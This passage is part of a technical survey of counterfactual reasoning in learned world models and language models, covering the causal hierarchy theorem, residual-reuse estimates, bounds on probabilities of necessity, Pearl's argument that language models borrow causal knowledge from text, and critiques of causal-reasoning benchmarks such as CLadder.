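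This is strong evidence that imagined branches can improve a robot's behaviour, but they cannot fully replace a restorable simulator. If a world model has wrongly learned that gentle grips break cups, it will repeat the mistake in every branch until physical trials correct it. The branches can also differ in their random draws, the problem noted in the first section. *Look Back* (2026) proposes training on pairs that share their randomness, but this still requires a source of such pairs. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) needs no such pairs because it assumes that actions and disturbances act as separate forces, an approach discussed in the next section.

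### What people supply to each method

None of these methods discovers causes from raw experience alone.

| Method | What changes in training | Where the targets come from | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-JEPA | The predictor's input | The same recording | Recordings, the number of slots and, for CLEVRER, labelled answers |
| Do-JEPA | The action in a simulator | A second run from the same state | The simulator's physics, the actions to compare and, for some losses, slots that match objects |
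| CI-JEPA | The image | The encoder's response to the edited image | The edits, and a judgement about which ones matter |

Do-JEPA depends most on human-supplied context, because programmers must first write down the physics that the world model is supposed to learn. It is therefore better suited to transferring causal knowledge from a simulator into a fast, image-based model than to discovering such knowledge in a new environment.

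The reference action is also a human choice, and it determines what counts as an effect. In CausalWorld, the reference action was moving the joints in the opposite direction, rather than doing nothing. Suppose pushing left and pushing right would both knock over the same vase in the same way. Comparing the two runs would then show no effect on the vase, and the invariance loss would train the model to predict none. Comparing each push with doing nothing would show the damage.

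## What would have happened in a single event

A simulator can run the same moment twice with different actions, but outside a simulator every event happens only once. The drone calculation in the first section gave an answer because it started from a known equation for the drift. A world model has to learn that equation from recordings, but no number of recordings can determine it, even if the robot chose every action at random.

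### Two mechanisms that fit the same data

*Counterfactual World Models*, released in November 2026, uses a small example to show the problem. Let U be a hidden disturbance that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and let Y(a) be the outcome under action a.

1. Under action a, the outcome equals the disturbance, so Y(a) = U.
2. Under another action a′, there are two candidate mechanisms, Y(a′) = U and Y(a′) = 1 − U.
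3. Since U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so is 1 − U. Both mechanisms therefore produce the same distribution of outcomes under a′.
4. Each event shows the outcome of one action only. Recordings and randomised trials therefore fit both mechanisms equally well, however many events they contain.
5. Now suppose that a robot takes action a and the outcome is 0.9. Then U = 0.9, and under a′ the outcome would have been 0.9 by the first mechanism and 0.1 by the second.

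The data determine the distribution of outcomes for each action but not the *coupling*, the rule that pairs each outcome under a with the outcome the same disturbance would have produced under a′. In this example, the guess with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, halfway between the two candidates. That was also the best guess before the robot acted, so seeing the outcome has not helped.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

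*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the *causal hierarchy theorem*. For almost every structural causal model with finitely many observable variables and values, there is another model that predicts the same result for every possible experiment but gives a different answer to some counterfactual question. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

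They give the example of a patient who took a treatment and died, in a trial where the same share of patients, say half, recovered with the treatment as without it. The treatment may do nothing, in which case the patient would have died anyway. Or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have recovered, in which case this patient would have lived without it. The trial cannot distinguish the two cases.

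The exceptions include fully deterministic relationships. If a light is on exactly when its switch is on, any model that fits the experiments must have the light follow the switch every time, which leaves no uncertainty about single events. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) extends the analysis to infinite models and finds exceptions there too.

The theorem does not establish how large the disagreement is. Its proof constructs the rival model by swapping two outcomes with a small probability, so the two models may give nearly the same answer. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, because people can often answer a higher-level question by adding assumptions to lower-level data.

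### Why a perfect generative model does not escape

Many world models generate outcomes from random numbers, but inferring the number behind an outcome and reusing it with a different action fails to establish what would have happened. The drone example shows why. Suppose a model has learned the original equation, in which the drone drifts 2 + n metres with the thruster on and n metres with it off, where n is random noise. If the drone drifted 5 metres with the thruster on, n was 3, so the model gives the same answer as before, a drift of 3 metres without the thruster.

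If gusts towards the zone and away from it are equally common and equally strong, a second model fits the recordings just as well. Its drift is 2 + n with the thruster on and −n without it. This model gives the same distribution of drifts for each action but predicts that the drone would have moved 3 metres away from the zone without the thruster. *WhatIf*, also from November 2026, uses such a sign change to prove that factual data do not determine individual effects.

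*Counterfactual World Models* generalises the argument. Let T_a be the function that turns noise into an outcome under action a. If the outcome was y, the model's counterfactual is

T_a′(T_a⁻¹(y))

where T_a⁻¹ recovers the noise. Now relabel the noise for action a′ with a function G that leaves its distribution unchanged, as flipping the sign did for the drone. The counterfactual becomes

T_a′(G(T_a⁻¹(y)))

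but every factual prediction stays the same. Relabelling the noise in the same way for both actions would cancel out. Nothing in the training data forces the labels for different actions to match, however large the model or accurate its predictions. Running a video generator twice with the same random seed and two different actions therefore does not guarantee that the same gust blows in both videos.

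### What restores an answer

A model can answer the question if somebody supplies the missing link between the two outcomes. There are four common ways to do so.

- *Additive disturbances.* The disturbance adds the same amount to the outcome whatever the action. A gust that pushes the drone 3 metres with the thruster on also pushes it 3 metres with the thruster off.
- *Rank preservation.* Under every action, a larger disturbance produces a larger outcome. If the drone drifted further than on 90 per cent of flights with the thruster on, then without it the drone would have drifted further than on 90 per cent of flights with the thruster off. This works even if the two distributions have different shapes, but it requires a single disturbance and a single outcome.
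- *Paired outcomes.* Somebody observes the same event under both actions, as in the paired simulator runs of Do-JEPA. Ness, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2026), in *Multiverse Mechanica*, built a fantasy combat game for this purpose. It can replay an archer's attack with the same starting state and random seed, once against a warrior with a shield and once against the same warrior without one.
- *A known mechanism.* An engineer who knows the true equations can follow the three-step procedure from the first section.

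The first two are assumptions that factual data cannot confirm, because a mechanism that violates them can produce the same data. Paired outcomes and known mechanisms are rarely available outside simulators. Unless an experiment can hold the disturbance fixed, people must supply the link between the two outcomes as context.

### Reusing the difference between prediction and outcome

The method in *Counterfactual World Models* relies on additive disturbances. It justifies that assumption by physics, at least as an approximation. Suppose a world model predicts that a boat will move 10 metres on its present heading, and the boat moves 12. The model also predicts that the boat would have moved 4 metres on another heading. The 2 extra metres presumably came from a current, which would have pushed the boat on the other heading as well. The estimate is therefore

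12 + 4 − 10 = 6 metres

In general, if μ(z, a) is the predicted next representation after action a in state z, and z_next is the one observed, the estimate for a′ is

z_next + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)

The method, called *residual reuse*, needs only two predictions from an ordinary world model and no further training. It does not have to identify the current, because every current that would have carried the boat the same 2 extra metres leads to the same estimate. Any error shared equally by both predictions cancels out. If disturbances are additive and the model's average predictions are correct, the estimate is exact, and no other rule is exact in every additive world.

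Residual reuse gives the wrong answer when the disturbance scales the action. Suppose a worn motor delivers only 80 per cent of any command, so a part commanded to move 10 centimetres moves 8. The world model predicts that the part will move the full distance, so its prediction is 2 centimetres too high. For a command of 5, residual reuse subtracts the same 2 centimetres and gives 3, but the true answer is 4. The answer of 3 would have been correct if an opposing force had taken 2 centimetres off every movement.

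| Hidden cause | Command 10 | Command 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model's prediction) | 10 | 5 |
| Opposing force | 8 | 3 |
| Worn motor | 8 | 4 |

An observer who sees only that a command of 10 produced a movement of 8 cannot tell which of the last two rows applies.

When the average predictions are correct, the mean squared error of residual reuse equals the variance of Y(a′) − Y(a), which measures how much the effect of switching actions depends on the disturbance. Dividing this by the variance of Y(a′) gives the *interaction ratio*. Residual reuse is more accurate than the best prediction that ignores the observed outcome when the ratio is below 1, and less accurate when it is above 1. The ratio is 4 for the mechanism Y(a′) = 1 − U.

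### Why short steps help

A boat's engine and a current act as separate forces. Over a very short time, each moves the boat by an amount that hardly depends on the other. They start to interact only once the boat has reached a different place, where the current may be different. For a step of duration h, the root-mean-square error of residual reuse is at most

2Ch²

where C is a constant that depends on the system. An imperfect world model adds its own error in the predicted difference between the two actions.

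Halving the step h cuts this limit to a quarter. Everything moves less in a shorter step, but the movement caused by the disturbance only halves, so the share of its variance that the method fails to explain shrinks roughly in proportion to h². *Counterfactual World Models* also proves that no method with the same information can guarantee a substantially smaller error for short steps, even if it knows the exact distribution of outcomes for every action.

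The theorem does not specify how short a step must be, and recordings are not enough to determine it either. In a simulated sea, the required length depended on the size of the eddies. The interaction ratio was 0.08 when the shortest wavelength in the current was 5 boat lengths, and 0.49 when it was 1.25. How fast the eddies changed made almost no difference, because the boat would have met the current at the same moments on either heading.

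Ordinary data can reveal some cases where the disturbance interacts with the action. For example, a motor with varying wear produces a wider spread of movements for large commands than for small ones. An equal spread does not rule out an interaction, because U and 1 − U have the same spread but give opposite counterfactual answers.

### Results in simulators

The experiments used images from physics simulators, pretrained image encoders with fixed weights, and predictors trained only on factual events. Each test event had a hidden disturbance, such as an error in a motor's target position. The experimenters replayed each event with the same disturbance but different actions, and used these replays only for scoring. They scored each method by its R² against the true counterfactual outcomes, as a percentage. They set the disturbances so that even a predictor with full knowledge of the simulator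 would score only about 50 per cent without seeing the original event's outcome.

Reusing residuals raised R² from 38–46 per cent to 86–96 per cent with three encoders on four simulators. The table gives the results for one encoder. It also includes an underwater vehicle that needed sixteen times more training data and a test in which the fault scaled the command.

| Simulator and quantity | World model alone | Best possible without the outcome | With residual reuse |
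|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand, wrist angles | 38.1 | 49.1 | 85.6 |
| Ball-in-cup toy, position of the cup | 41.6 | 51.1 | 94.2 |
| Robot arm, position of its tip | 44.8 | 50.0 | 95.7 |
| Glass of liquid, position of the glass | 42.1 | 50.6 | 94.8 |
| Underwater vehicle, tilt | 47.4 | 51.8 | 93.5 |
| Robot hand, fault that scales the command | 41.4 | 52.4 | −11.8 |

A control test suggests that the improvement comes from information about the particular event. When the experimenters corrected each prediction with the outcome of a different disturbance, R² on the first four simulators fell to between −15 and 6 per cent. Simply copying the observed outcome gave an R² of 7 to 44 per cent.

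These scores depend on a probe that must be trained on labelled images. The correction works better on the physical quantities that the probe recovers than on the raw representation, where R² was 73–94 per cent on the four simulators. It does not work on pixels. Adding the difference between two average images to a picture of a boat leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy, because the boat's edges no longer line up with the correction.

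The tests were also favourable to the method. Most of the disturbances were offsets, which the theory handles best, and the scores cover only parts that the robot drives directly. They include the position of the glass but not the movement of the liquid, and the cup but not the ball. An investigator would often care most about these indirect effects, such as whether a different movement would have avoided a spill. The test actions were also random, which ruled out the kind of confounding in the fragile-cups example.

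### Failures at contacts

The method fails when objects can collide, because a small change in movement can decide whether they do. Suppose that, depending on the disturbance, half of short pushes hit a block and move it at 10 centimetres per second, and half miss. Long pushes always hit the block and give it the same speed. The average speed is then 5 for short pushes and 10 for long ones. If a short push misses, the estimate for a long push is 0 + 10 − 5 = 5. If it hits, the estimate is 10 + 10 − 5 = 15. The true speed is 10 in both cases, so the world model's prediction would have been right without the correction.

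Residual reuse failed in the same way on the block-pushing task Push-T. Even with correct average predictions from the simulator, it explained 5.6 per cent of the variation in the block's sideways speed, −15.5 per cent for its speed in the other direction and −44.4 per cent for its spin. The best predictions that ignored the outcome explained between 20 and 39 per cent. Better training cannot fix this, because these tests involved no learned model. The failure is a serious limit for robots that handle objects, since most of the accidents an overseer would want to investigate involve a collision, a slip or a fall.

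### Finding a better action in hindsight

*Counterfactual World Models* also tests whether the estimates are good enough to choose actions. After an event, a planner receives a goal that a different action would have reached under the same disturbance, and must find such an action. The experimenters then replay the event with the planner's choice and check whether the outcome is close enough to the goal.

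Planners that reused the residual succeeded in 35–69 per cent of events. The same world models without this correction succeeded in 9–25 per cent, and a planner that knew the true simulator but averaged over possible disturbances succeeded in 14–23 per cent. Correcting a world model with one observed outcome therefore led to more successes than knowing the average dynamics perfectly. A planner that knew both the simulator and the disturbance always succeeded, so the estimates are still far from perfect.

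The correction helps with later decisions only if the disturbance lasts. Over three steps with a persistent fault, it raised success from 4–25 per cent to 11–51 per cent. When every step had a new disturbance, it changed success by between −4 and +6 percentage points. With no disturbance, it lowered success by 4 to 15 points, because the planner attributed the model's own errors to the environment.

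### Inferring the hidden physics

*WhatIf* proposes to infer why the outcome differed from the prediction. The model uses a robot's history and the latest outcome to estimate hidden properties, such as mass and friction, and the momentary noise. It then works out which objects would touch under each alternative action and how strongly they would affect one another. In one example, a gripper pushes a red block into a blue one. If the gripper had grasped the red block instead, the collision might not have happened, so the model removes the link between the blocks before it predicts the outcome.

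The estimate again starts from the observed outcome:

observed outcome + Φ(ξ, a′) − Φ(ξ, a)

where ξ is the inferred physical situation and Φ is the model's prediction for that situation. Residual reuse adds the average difference between two actions, whereas this formula adds the difference for the particular event. If the model correctly infers that the motor delivers 80 per cent, it predicts 8 and 4 centimetres for the two commands, and the estimate is 8 + 4 − 8 = 4. In principle, the same approach can handle contacts.

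But if the model wrongly infers an opposing force, it predicts 8 and 3, and the estimate is 3 again. More evidence about the same motor can help, because a command of 20 would move the part 16 centimetres if the motor is worn and 18 if there is an opposing force. Repeated trials can reveal persistent properties, such as wear, mass or friction, but not a gust that blew only once.

*WhatIf* uses a *round-trip loss* to try to keep the inferred situation independent of the action. The model predicts the outcome of an alternative action, infers the situation from that prediction, and must then recover the original outcome. This can catch some inconsistent models, but it cannot identify the true one. In the second drone model, for example, a drift of 5 metres becomes −3 without the thruster. Working back from −3 gives n = 3 and a drift of 5 again, so the wrong model passes. The counterfactual answer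 still depends on the structure the designers built in.

To separate bad choices from bad luck, the paper also defines a measure of how much the best alternative action would have improved the outcome in the same situation. If it is zero, no available action would have done better. *WhatIf* describes planned tests in simulators and reports no results, so there is no evidence yet that its model infers hidden physics well enough to beat residual reuse.

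### Giving a range instead of a number

A system can also report every answer the data allow. *WorldKernel* (Rovai, 2026) gives the example of a randomised trial in which 70 per cent of patients recover with a treatment and 50 per cent recover without it. The quantity of interest is the *probability of necessity*, which is the probability that a patient who recovered with the treatment would not have recovered without it.

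In a group of 100 patients, 70 would recover with the treatment and 50 without it. If the treatment never harms anyone, those 50 would recover either way and the other 20 need the treatment, so the probability that a patient who recovered with the treatment needed it is 20/70, or 0.286. If recovery with the treatment is independent of recovery without it, 35 would recover either way, and the probability is 35/70, or 0.5. The smallest number who could recover either way is 70 + 50 − 100, or 20, which gives a probability of 50/70, or 0.714. The trial results are consistent with any value from 0.286 to 0.714, and a larger trial would not narrow this range.

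Such a range is sometimes enough for a decision. If a court must decide whether the treatment was more likely than not to have been necessary, this trial cannot settle the question, because 0.5 lies inside the range. But if 90 per cent had recovered with the treatment and 10 per cent without it, the probability would have been at least 80/90, or 0.889, and the court could conclude that the treatment was more likely than not to have been necessary.

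Rovai tested the approach on 300 random causal models with yes-or-no variables. The ranges always contained the true value, which is guaranteed when the input probabilities are exact. Assuming independence instead gave a single number that was wrong by 0.18 on average. A language model that received the same data was wrong by 0.23 on average, and for 28 per cent of the causal models it gave a value outside the possible range. In a second set of 300 models, where the treatment also acted through an intermediate variable, assuming independence gave the wrong sign for the treatment's direct effect 27 per cent of the time, which can make a harmful effect look helpful.

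*Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) had already shown how to calculate the narrowest valid range for any causal graph over variables with finitely many values. But with 40 alternative treatments, the exact calculation in *WorldKernel* has about a trillion unknowns, so Rovai replaces it with an approximation that has 820. The approximation never excludes a possible answer, though its range is sometimes wider than necessary. Even so, the tests involve small sets of yes-or-no variables, which are far simpler than the hundreds of continuous numbers in a JEPA's representation.

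Extra knowledge narrows the range. In the trial example, assuming that the treatment never harms anyone reduces it to the single value 0.286. Rovai found that logical facts about some variables, such as one category containing another, also narrowed the ranges for other variables, by 32 per cent on average in one test. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026), which studies counterfactuals where chosen hidden factors may differ between the two worlds, reports that adding one quantity linking those worlds narrowed its ranges considerably. Observational data cannot determine that quantity, so the paper recommends either justifying it scientifically or varying it to see how much the answer changes.

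## The argument that language models borrow causal knowledge from people

Developers train large language models mainly by having them predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Such a model has never given anyone aspirin or flown a drone, yet it can fluently answer questions about interventions and individual counterfactuals. Observations alone do not determine those answers. Judea Pearl argues that the model gets them from people, who worked out the causes and wrote them down.

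### Pearl's argument

Pearl made this argument in a 2026 podcast interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, using smoking as his example. A language model is trained on articles by physicians who have already interpreted samples of patients who did and didn't smoke, rather than on the samples themselves. Pearl calls this input "assumptions-laden world models". His argument can be stated as three premises and a conclusion.

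1. *What the text contains.* Training text includes causal conclusions that people have already drawn, along with the assumptions behind them.
2. *What observation can yield.* Because of the causal hierarchy, records of who smoked and who fell ill do not by themselves determine what would happen if somebody made people smoke.
3. *What scale can change.* A larger model with more observational data faces the same limit.
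4. *Conclusion.* The causal knowledge in a language model's correct answers comes from the authors of its training text. The model also inherits their biases, and with only raw data it would be in "the same difficulty" as people are.

Pearl did not discuss scale in the interview. The third premise comes from an older passage, which Lampinen, Chan and colleagues quote in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). In that passage, Pearl writes that a system's training objective makes no difference as long as it refers only to observed data.

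The premises support Pearl's claim about where language models' causal knowledge came from, but his claim about what the models can do needs separate evidence. He proposes a test in which a system must work as an automated scientist, using raw data on patients, smoking and cancer and some experiments it can run. He thinks today's language models would fail without access to internet articles. But a system that runs experiments has interventional data, so the hierarchy no longer rules out success, and whether the system would fail is an empirical question. Pearl seems to accept this. When the interviewer asked whether robots could experiment at random, feed the results into a language model and repeat until they discovered things, he answered "Sure", though he still wanted to know how people do it.

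In 2018 Pearl took the stronger position that machine learning hardly went beyond association. In an interview by the science writer Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said that ChatGPT had made him "reconsider my proof". He had not considered that the training text might contain causal information. He also said that the restrictions of the hierarchy no longer held. His 2026 version is more accurate, because the mathematical result still holds for purely observational data, and text is not purely observational. In both 2023 and 2026, he conceded that a system can learn correct answers to causal questions just by reading.

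### Three kinds of human-supplied context

People can supply causal information through the training text, the prompt, or the design of the task. Pearl's favourite example, a firing squad, shows why it helps to distinguish these. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner on their captain's signal. When Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had not fired, ChatGPT answered, after some prompting, that the second soldier's shot would still have killed him. But the example comes with the rules that each soldier always fires on the signal and that one shot is enough to kill, so the model had to apply these rules rather than discover them. Its success depended on information in the prompt, while Pearl's argument is about training text.

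| What people supply | Example | How to test a model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal statements in training text | An article stating that smoking causes cancer | Ask about a mechanism that nobody has written about |
| Facts or a causal graph in the prompt | The rules of the firing squad | Provide only measurements |
| Variables, tools or simulators | A list of settings that the model may change | Let the system decide what to measure and how |

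Removing one kind of context from a test leaves the others in place. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that most tests of causal reasoning in language models give the model the variables, the evidence, the graph or the question. In their own test, a model must predict a crystal's resonance frequency from its other properties. They randomly generate the equations relating these properties for each trial, so no article can contain the answer. But they still name the properties and tell the model whether the equations are linear or quadratic.

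### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, developed a more formal version of the argument about training text. They start with the example that temperature falls with altitude. One can infer this from measurements in many places, with suitable assumptions, or read it on Wikipedia. The causal hierarchy theorem, described in the previous section, rules out answering causal questions from observational data without causal assumptions. Zečević and colleagues see a "loop hole" because the observed data may themselves state the assumptions.

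Their main example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Half of the rich countries eat a lot of chocolate, and half of them, independently, have many laureates. Poor countries have neither. A quarter of all countries therefore have many laureates, but among countries that eat a lot of chocolate the share is a half, because all of those are rich. If X = 1 stands for high chocolate consumption and Y = 1 for many laureates, then

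P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1/2, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/4

since making people eat chocolate does not make a country rich. The figures for chocolate and laureates do not reveal the second number, but a sentence stating that wealth causes both, and that neither causes the other, settles the matter. For a language model, this sentence is one more piece of observed text, but it describes a causal graph. Zečević and colleagues use the term *meta SCM* for a structural causal model whose observational data answer interventional questions about another structural causal model.

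Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers causal questions correctly only because the facts appeared in its training data and repeating them was the best way to reduce the training error. This would also explain why models are sometimes wrong, since they learn false statements in the same way as true ones. Proving the conjecture would require finding the facts in the training data and showing that they are the best answers under the training objective. They concede that these steps are "arguably infeasible or at least fiendishly difficult to validate", and they tested only whether models give the right answers.

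One of their results counts against a literal reading of the conjecture. They asked models about chains of causes with made-up names, such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4, released in 2023, answered all six questions correctly, although nobody had written about what a Quab causes. It may have learned from text the general rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. But if general rules count as borrowed facts, the conjecture also covers students who learn logic from a textbook and apply it to new problems, and "parrot" describes them poorly.

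### Learning from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues, all but one of them at Google DeepMind, reply that passive data need not be observational. The results in a scientific paper are experimental even for someone who only reads about them. The internet also contains many descriptions of people changing something, seeing what happened and explaining why, including everyday accounts of debugging software. Pearl's first premise allows for this, but Lampinen and colleagues also argue that a reader of such accounts can learn how to experiment.

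Lampinen and colleagues tested this with an artificial system of five variables, A to E, whose causal graph changed in every episode.

1. A programmed expert set each variable in turn and observed the effects. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention.
2. A neural network learned to imitate recordings of the expert. It took no actions of its own during training.
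3. In all the recordings, D had no effect on E, direct or indirect.
4. In the test, the network acted for itself in new systems where D was the strongest influence on E.

The network earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or following correlations. It could not have copied the link from D to E, because the recordings never showed one. Instead, it used a borrowed method to find the link. The network still had to intervene during the test, because observing the new system was not enough.

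A second experiment used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a game described in words, colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, and the model could alter objects to find out which. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features mattered. The model could solve games where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

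These results refute the claim that passive training can never lead to causal discovery, but they do not show that it usually does. The graphs were small and had no loops. The researchers chose the variables and the possible actions, and supplied expert demonstrations of good experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect that systems with some active training will generally learn more robust strategies.

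### Evidence that agents collect themselves

By 2026, many language models work as agents that run code and experiments and read the results, so they gather some of their evidence themselves. In CausaLab, when GPT-5.2 could only observe, it predicted the crystal's frequency correctly in 92 per cent of trials with six variables, but its causal graph had an F1 score of 0.47. When it could also intervene, the F1 score rose to 0.80, though its predictions were right less often. This improvement in the graph is what Pearl's second premise would lead one to expect, and it shows that an agent can get past the limit by intervening.

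*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the test that Pearl proposed. In one part, an agent must repair a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a bioreactor, using at most 15 experiments. The names and units are realistic, but the effects of the controls are assigned at random, so textbook knowledge is little help. GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for a procedure that tried controls at random. A short script that tested the controls most correlated with the output reached 51 per cent, so success at this task does not require a sophisticated understanding of causes.

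Another part of ACED gives a rough idea of how much of an agent's performance comes from new evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 got 49 per cent of the causal questions and decisions right without data, and up to 94 per cent when it could sample data and intervene. The two figures come from partly different sets of tasks, but the gap is too large for prior knowledge to be the whole explanation.

None of this fully meets Pearl's condition that the system do without internet articles. The agents learned statistics, programming and the idea of a controlled experiment from text, and people listed the controls and wrote the simulators. But a language model that had read nothing could not understand the task. A fairer test would let the system borrow methods from people but not answers. The agents of 2026 have partly passed that test, in worlds where people chose the variables.

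### When borrowing matters

People borrow most of their causal knowledge too. Few people who know that smoking causes cancer have studied patients. In 2023, Pearl compared language models to pupils whose teachers had learned from books, and said "you can learn a lot of causal information from books". Borrowed knowledge is also often reliable. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) explains that the patterns in scientific text reflect real causes because the writers understood those causes.

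Pearl sees two differences between people and language models. People are born with a causal template, which they update as they learn, and babies discover causes without reading, for example by finding out which toys make a noise. The example of babies shows that reading is not necessary for learning about causes, but it leaves open whether a system that starts by reading can go on to experiment.

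People, too, learn less from evidence that others have chosen. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked adults to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. In the harder version, the machine needed two particular objects at once. Of the people who chose their own tests, 69 per cent identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched somebody else's tests. GPT-5 also chose its own tests, and it found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, compared with 34 of the 51 people who chose theirs. Having learned mainly from text therefore did not put GPT-5 at a disadvantage in working out a small, unfamiliar machine.

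Borrowing becomes a problem in situations that nobody has written about. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that language models' performance drops sharply on causal questions about events after their training data ends. An agent can make up for this if it can test its ideas easily and safely. But it cannot safely learn by trial what happens when somebody disables a power station's cooling system in a new way, so it has to extrapolate from what people wrote about other cases.

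Errors that the sources share are harder to notice. Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues shows how strongly explanations can steer a learner. In the training data, the rewarded object always stood out in all three of colour, shape and texture, so the rewards could not reveal which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those that learned explanations about texture chose by texture. A correct explanation can therefore supply information missing from the data, but a wrong one can mislead the learner just as effectively.

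Suppose a hundred articles repeat the confounded figures from the aspirin example in the first section and conclude that aspirin slows recovery. A language model trained on them may give the same wrong advice, and so may a second model that an overseer uses to check the first. If each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1 per cent of the time. If all their errors come from the same articles, both are wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the second model's agreement gives the overseer no further evidence that the advice is right. A randomised trial of aspirin would expose the mistake.

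## Tests of counterfactual reasoning in language models

Pearl argues that language models take their causal knowledge from text that people wrote. Researchers study how well the models reason with that knowledge using sets of test questions called benchmarks. The scores are hard to compare because the questions contain very different amounts of causal information.

- *A complete causal model.* The question lists the causes of the flood and gives the probabilities or equations that connect them. The language model only has to calculate.
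- *A passage of text.* The question comes with a report of the flood and asks whether the town would have stayed dry if an engineer had opened a gate earlier. The language model has to find the relevant causes in the report.
- *A bare premise.* The question asks what would have happened if nobody had ever built dams. The language model has to supply the causes from what it learned in training.

Researchers can mistakenly credit a model with knowledge that the prompt contained. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality*, warn that including true causal facts in a prompt can make a model seem better at discovering causes than it is.

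### A question with a complete causal model

CLadder, a program released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy, together with the correct answers. Most questions describe a causal graph in words and give some probabilities. Here is an invented question in the same style:

> Drainage affects soil moisture, and soil moisture affects the harvest. No other factors matter. The harvest is good in 35 per cent of undrained fields and 60 per cent of drained fields. Will draining a field increase the chance of a good harvest?

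The full solution has three steps.

1. Check the graph for common causes. Nothing affects both drainage and the harvest, so P(good | do(drained)) equals P(good | drained), which is 0.60. In the same way, the probability without drainage is 0.35.
2. Subtract to find the effect: 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25.
3. Compare the sign with the wording. The effect is positive and the question asks about an increase, so the answer is yes.

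A solver who skips the first step and just compares 35 with 60 gets the same answer. That shortcut would fail in the confounded aspirin example from the first section. But in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that it almost always works on CLadder's questions about average effects. A solver only has to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when the question gives seven probabilities.

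Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as a question's length, its first two numbers and the presence of certain words. It answered 87 per cent of the questions correctly. GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent when it answered directly and 95 per cent when it reasoned first. A high CLadder score is therefore poor evidence of causal reasoning unless it clearly exceeds the score a classifier can get from surface features.

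### Deleting what the answer depends on

Clarke and colleagues also tested five leading models on the questions with parts deleted. Deleting the background conditions, the causal graph or both lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting some or all of the probabilities lowered it more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

CLadder's questions rarely require the graph, so they cannot test whether a model uses it, which is a serious problem for the benchmark. It is less clear what this implies about the models. A model that receives two probabilities and no graph still has to answer yes or no, so comparing the numbers is a sensible guess, and the same model may still use the graph when it has one. A model that knows nothing about CLadder could also score above chance without the numbers, because in some of the graphs one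 factor cannot affect the other, whatever the numbers are. In many of the stories, the effects always go in the same direction, which a model might guess from ordinary knowledge of the subject.

Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely scored high because they learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. Many copies are public, and the patterns are easy to learn. Four open models that had scored between 52 and 64 per cent all exceeded 80 per cent after training on 2,000 questions. But the commercial models are all OpenAI's, and nobody outside the company can check what they were trained on. The scores for two types of question also suggest that surface patterns don't fully explain the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the GPT models reasoning before they answered.

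| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 58.6 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Counterfactuals with fixed rules | 48.6 | 88.9 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

In the collider bias questions, two independent causes share an effect. The correct answer is always no if the question is whether one cause affects the other, and always yes if the question is whether one does not affect the other. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should find these questions trivial, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 30 per cent of them wrong. On the counterfactual questions, the random forest did no better than guessing, while the GPT models got about 90 per cent right. The patterns that Clarke and colleagues identified do not explain the GPT models' accuracy on these questions, though the models may have used subtler ones.

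Some answers were very sensitive to wording. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 attempts, but almost never did after Clarke and colleagues deleted "hard" from "hard-working". The model seems to have answered directly, without reasoning first. On questions of the same type, it scored 75 per cent when answering directly and 99 per cent when reasoning first, so this sensitivity may apply mainly to direct answers.

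Results on CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, conflict. In tests by Clarke and colleagues, every commercial model from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, about the same as guessing. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, report 83.57 per cent for GPT-5.5. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the way the first test asked for answers may be at fault, because such different models all scored at chance, even with reasoning. The higher figure is not strong evidence of reasoning, because the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1 per cent on CounterBench.

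### Calculating through a larger model

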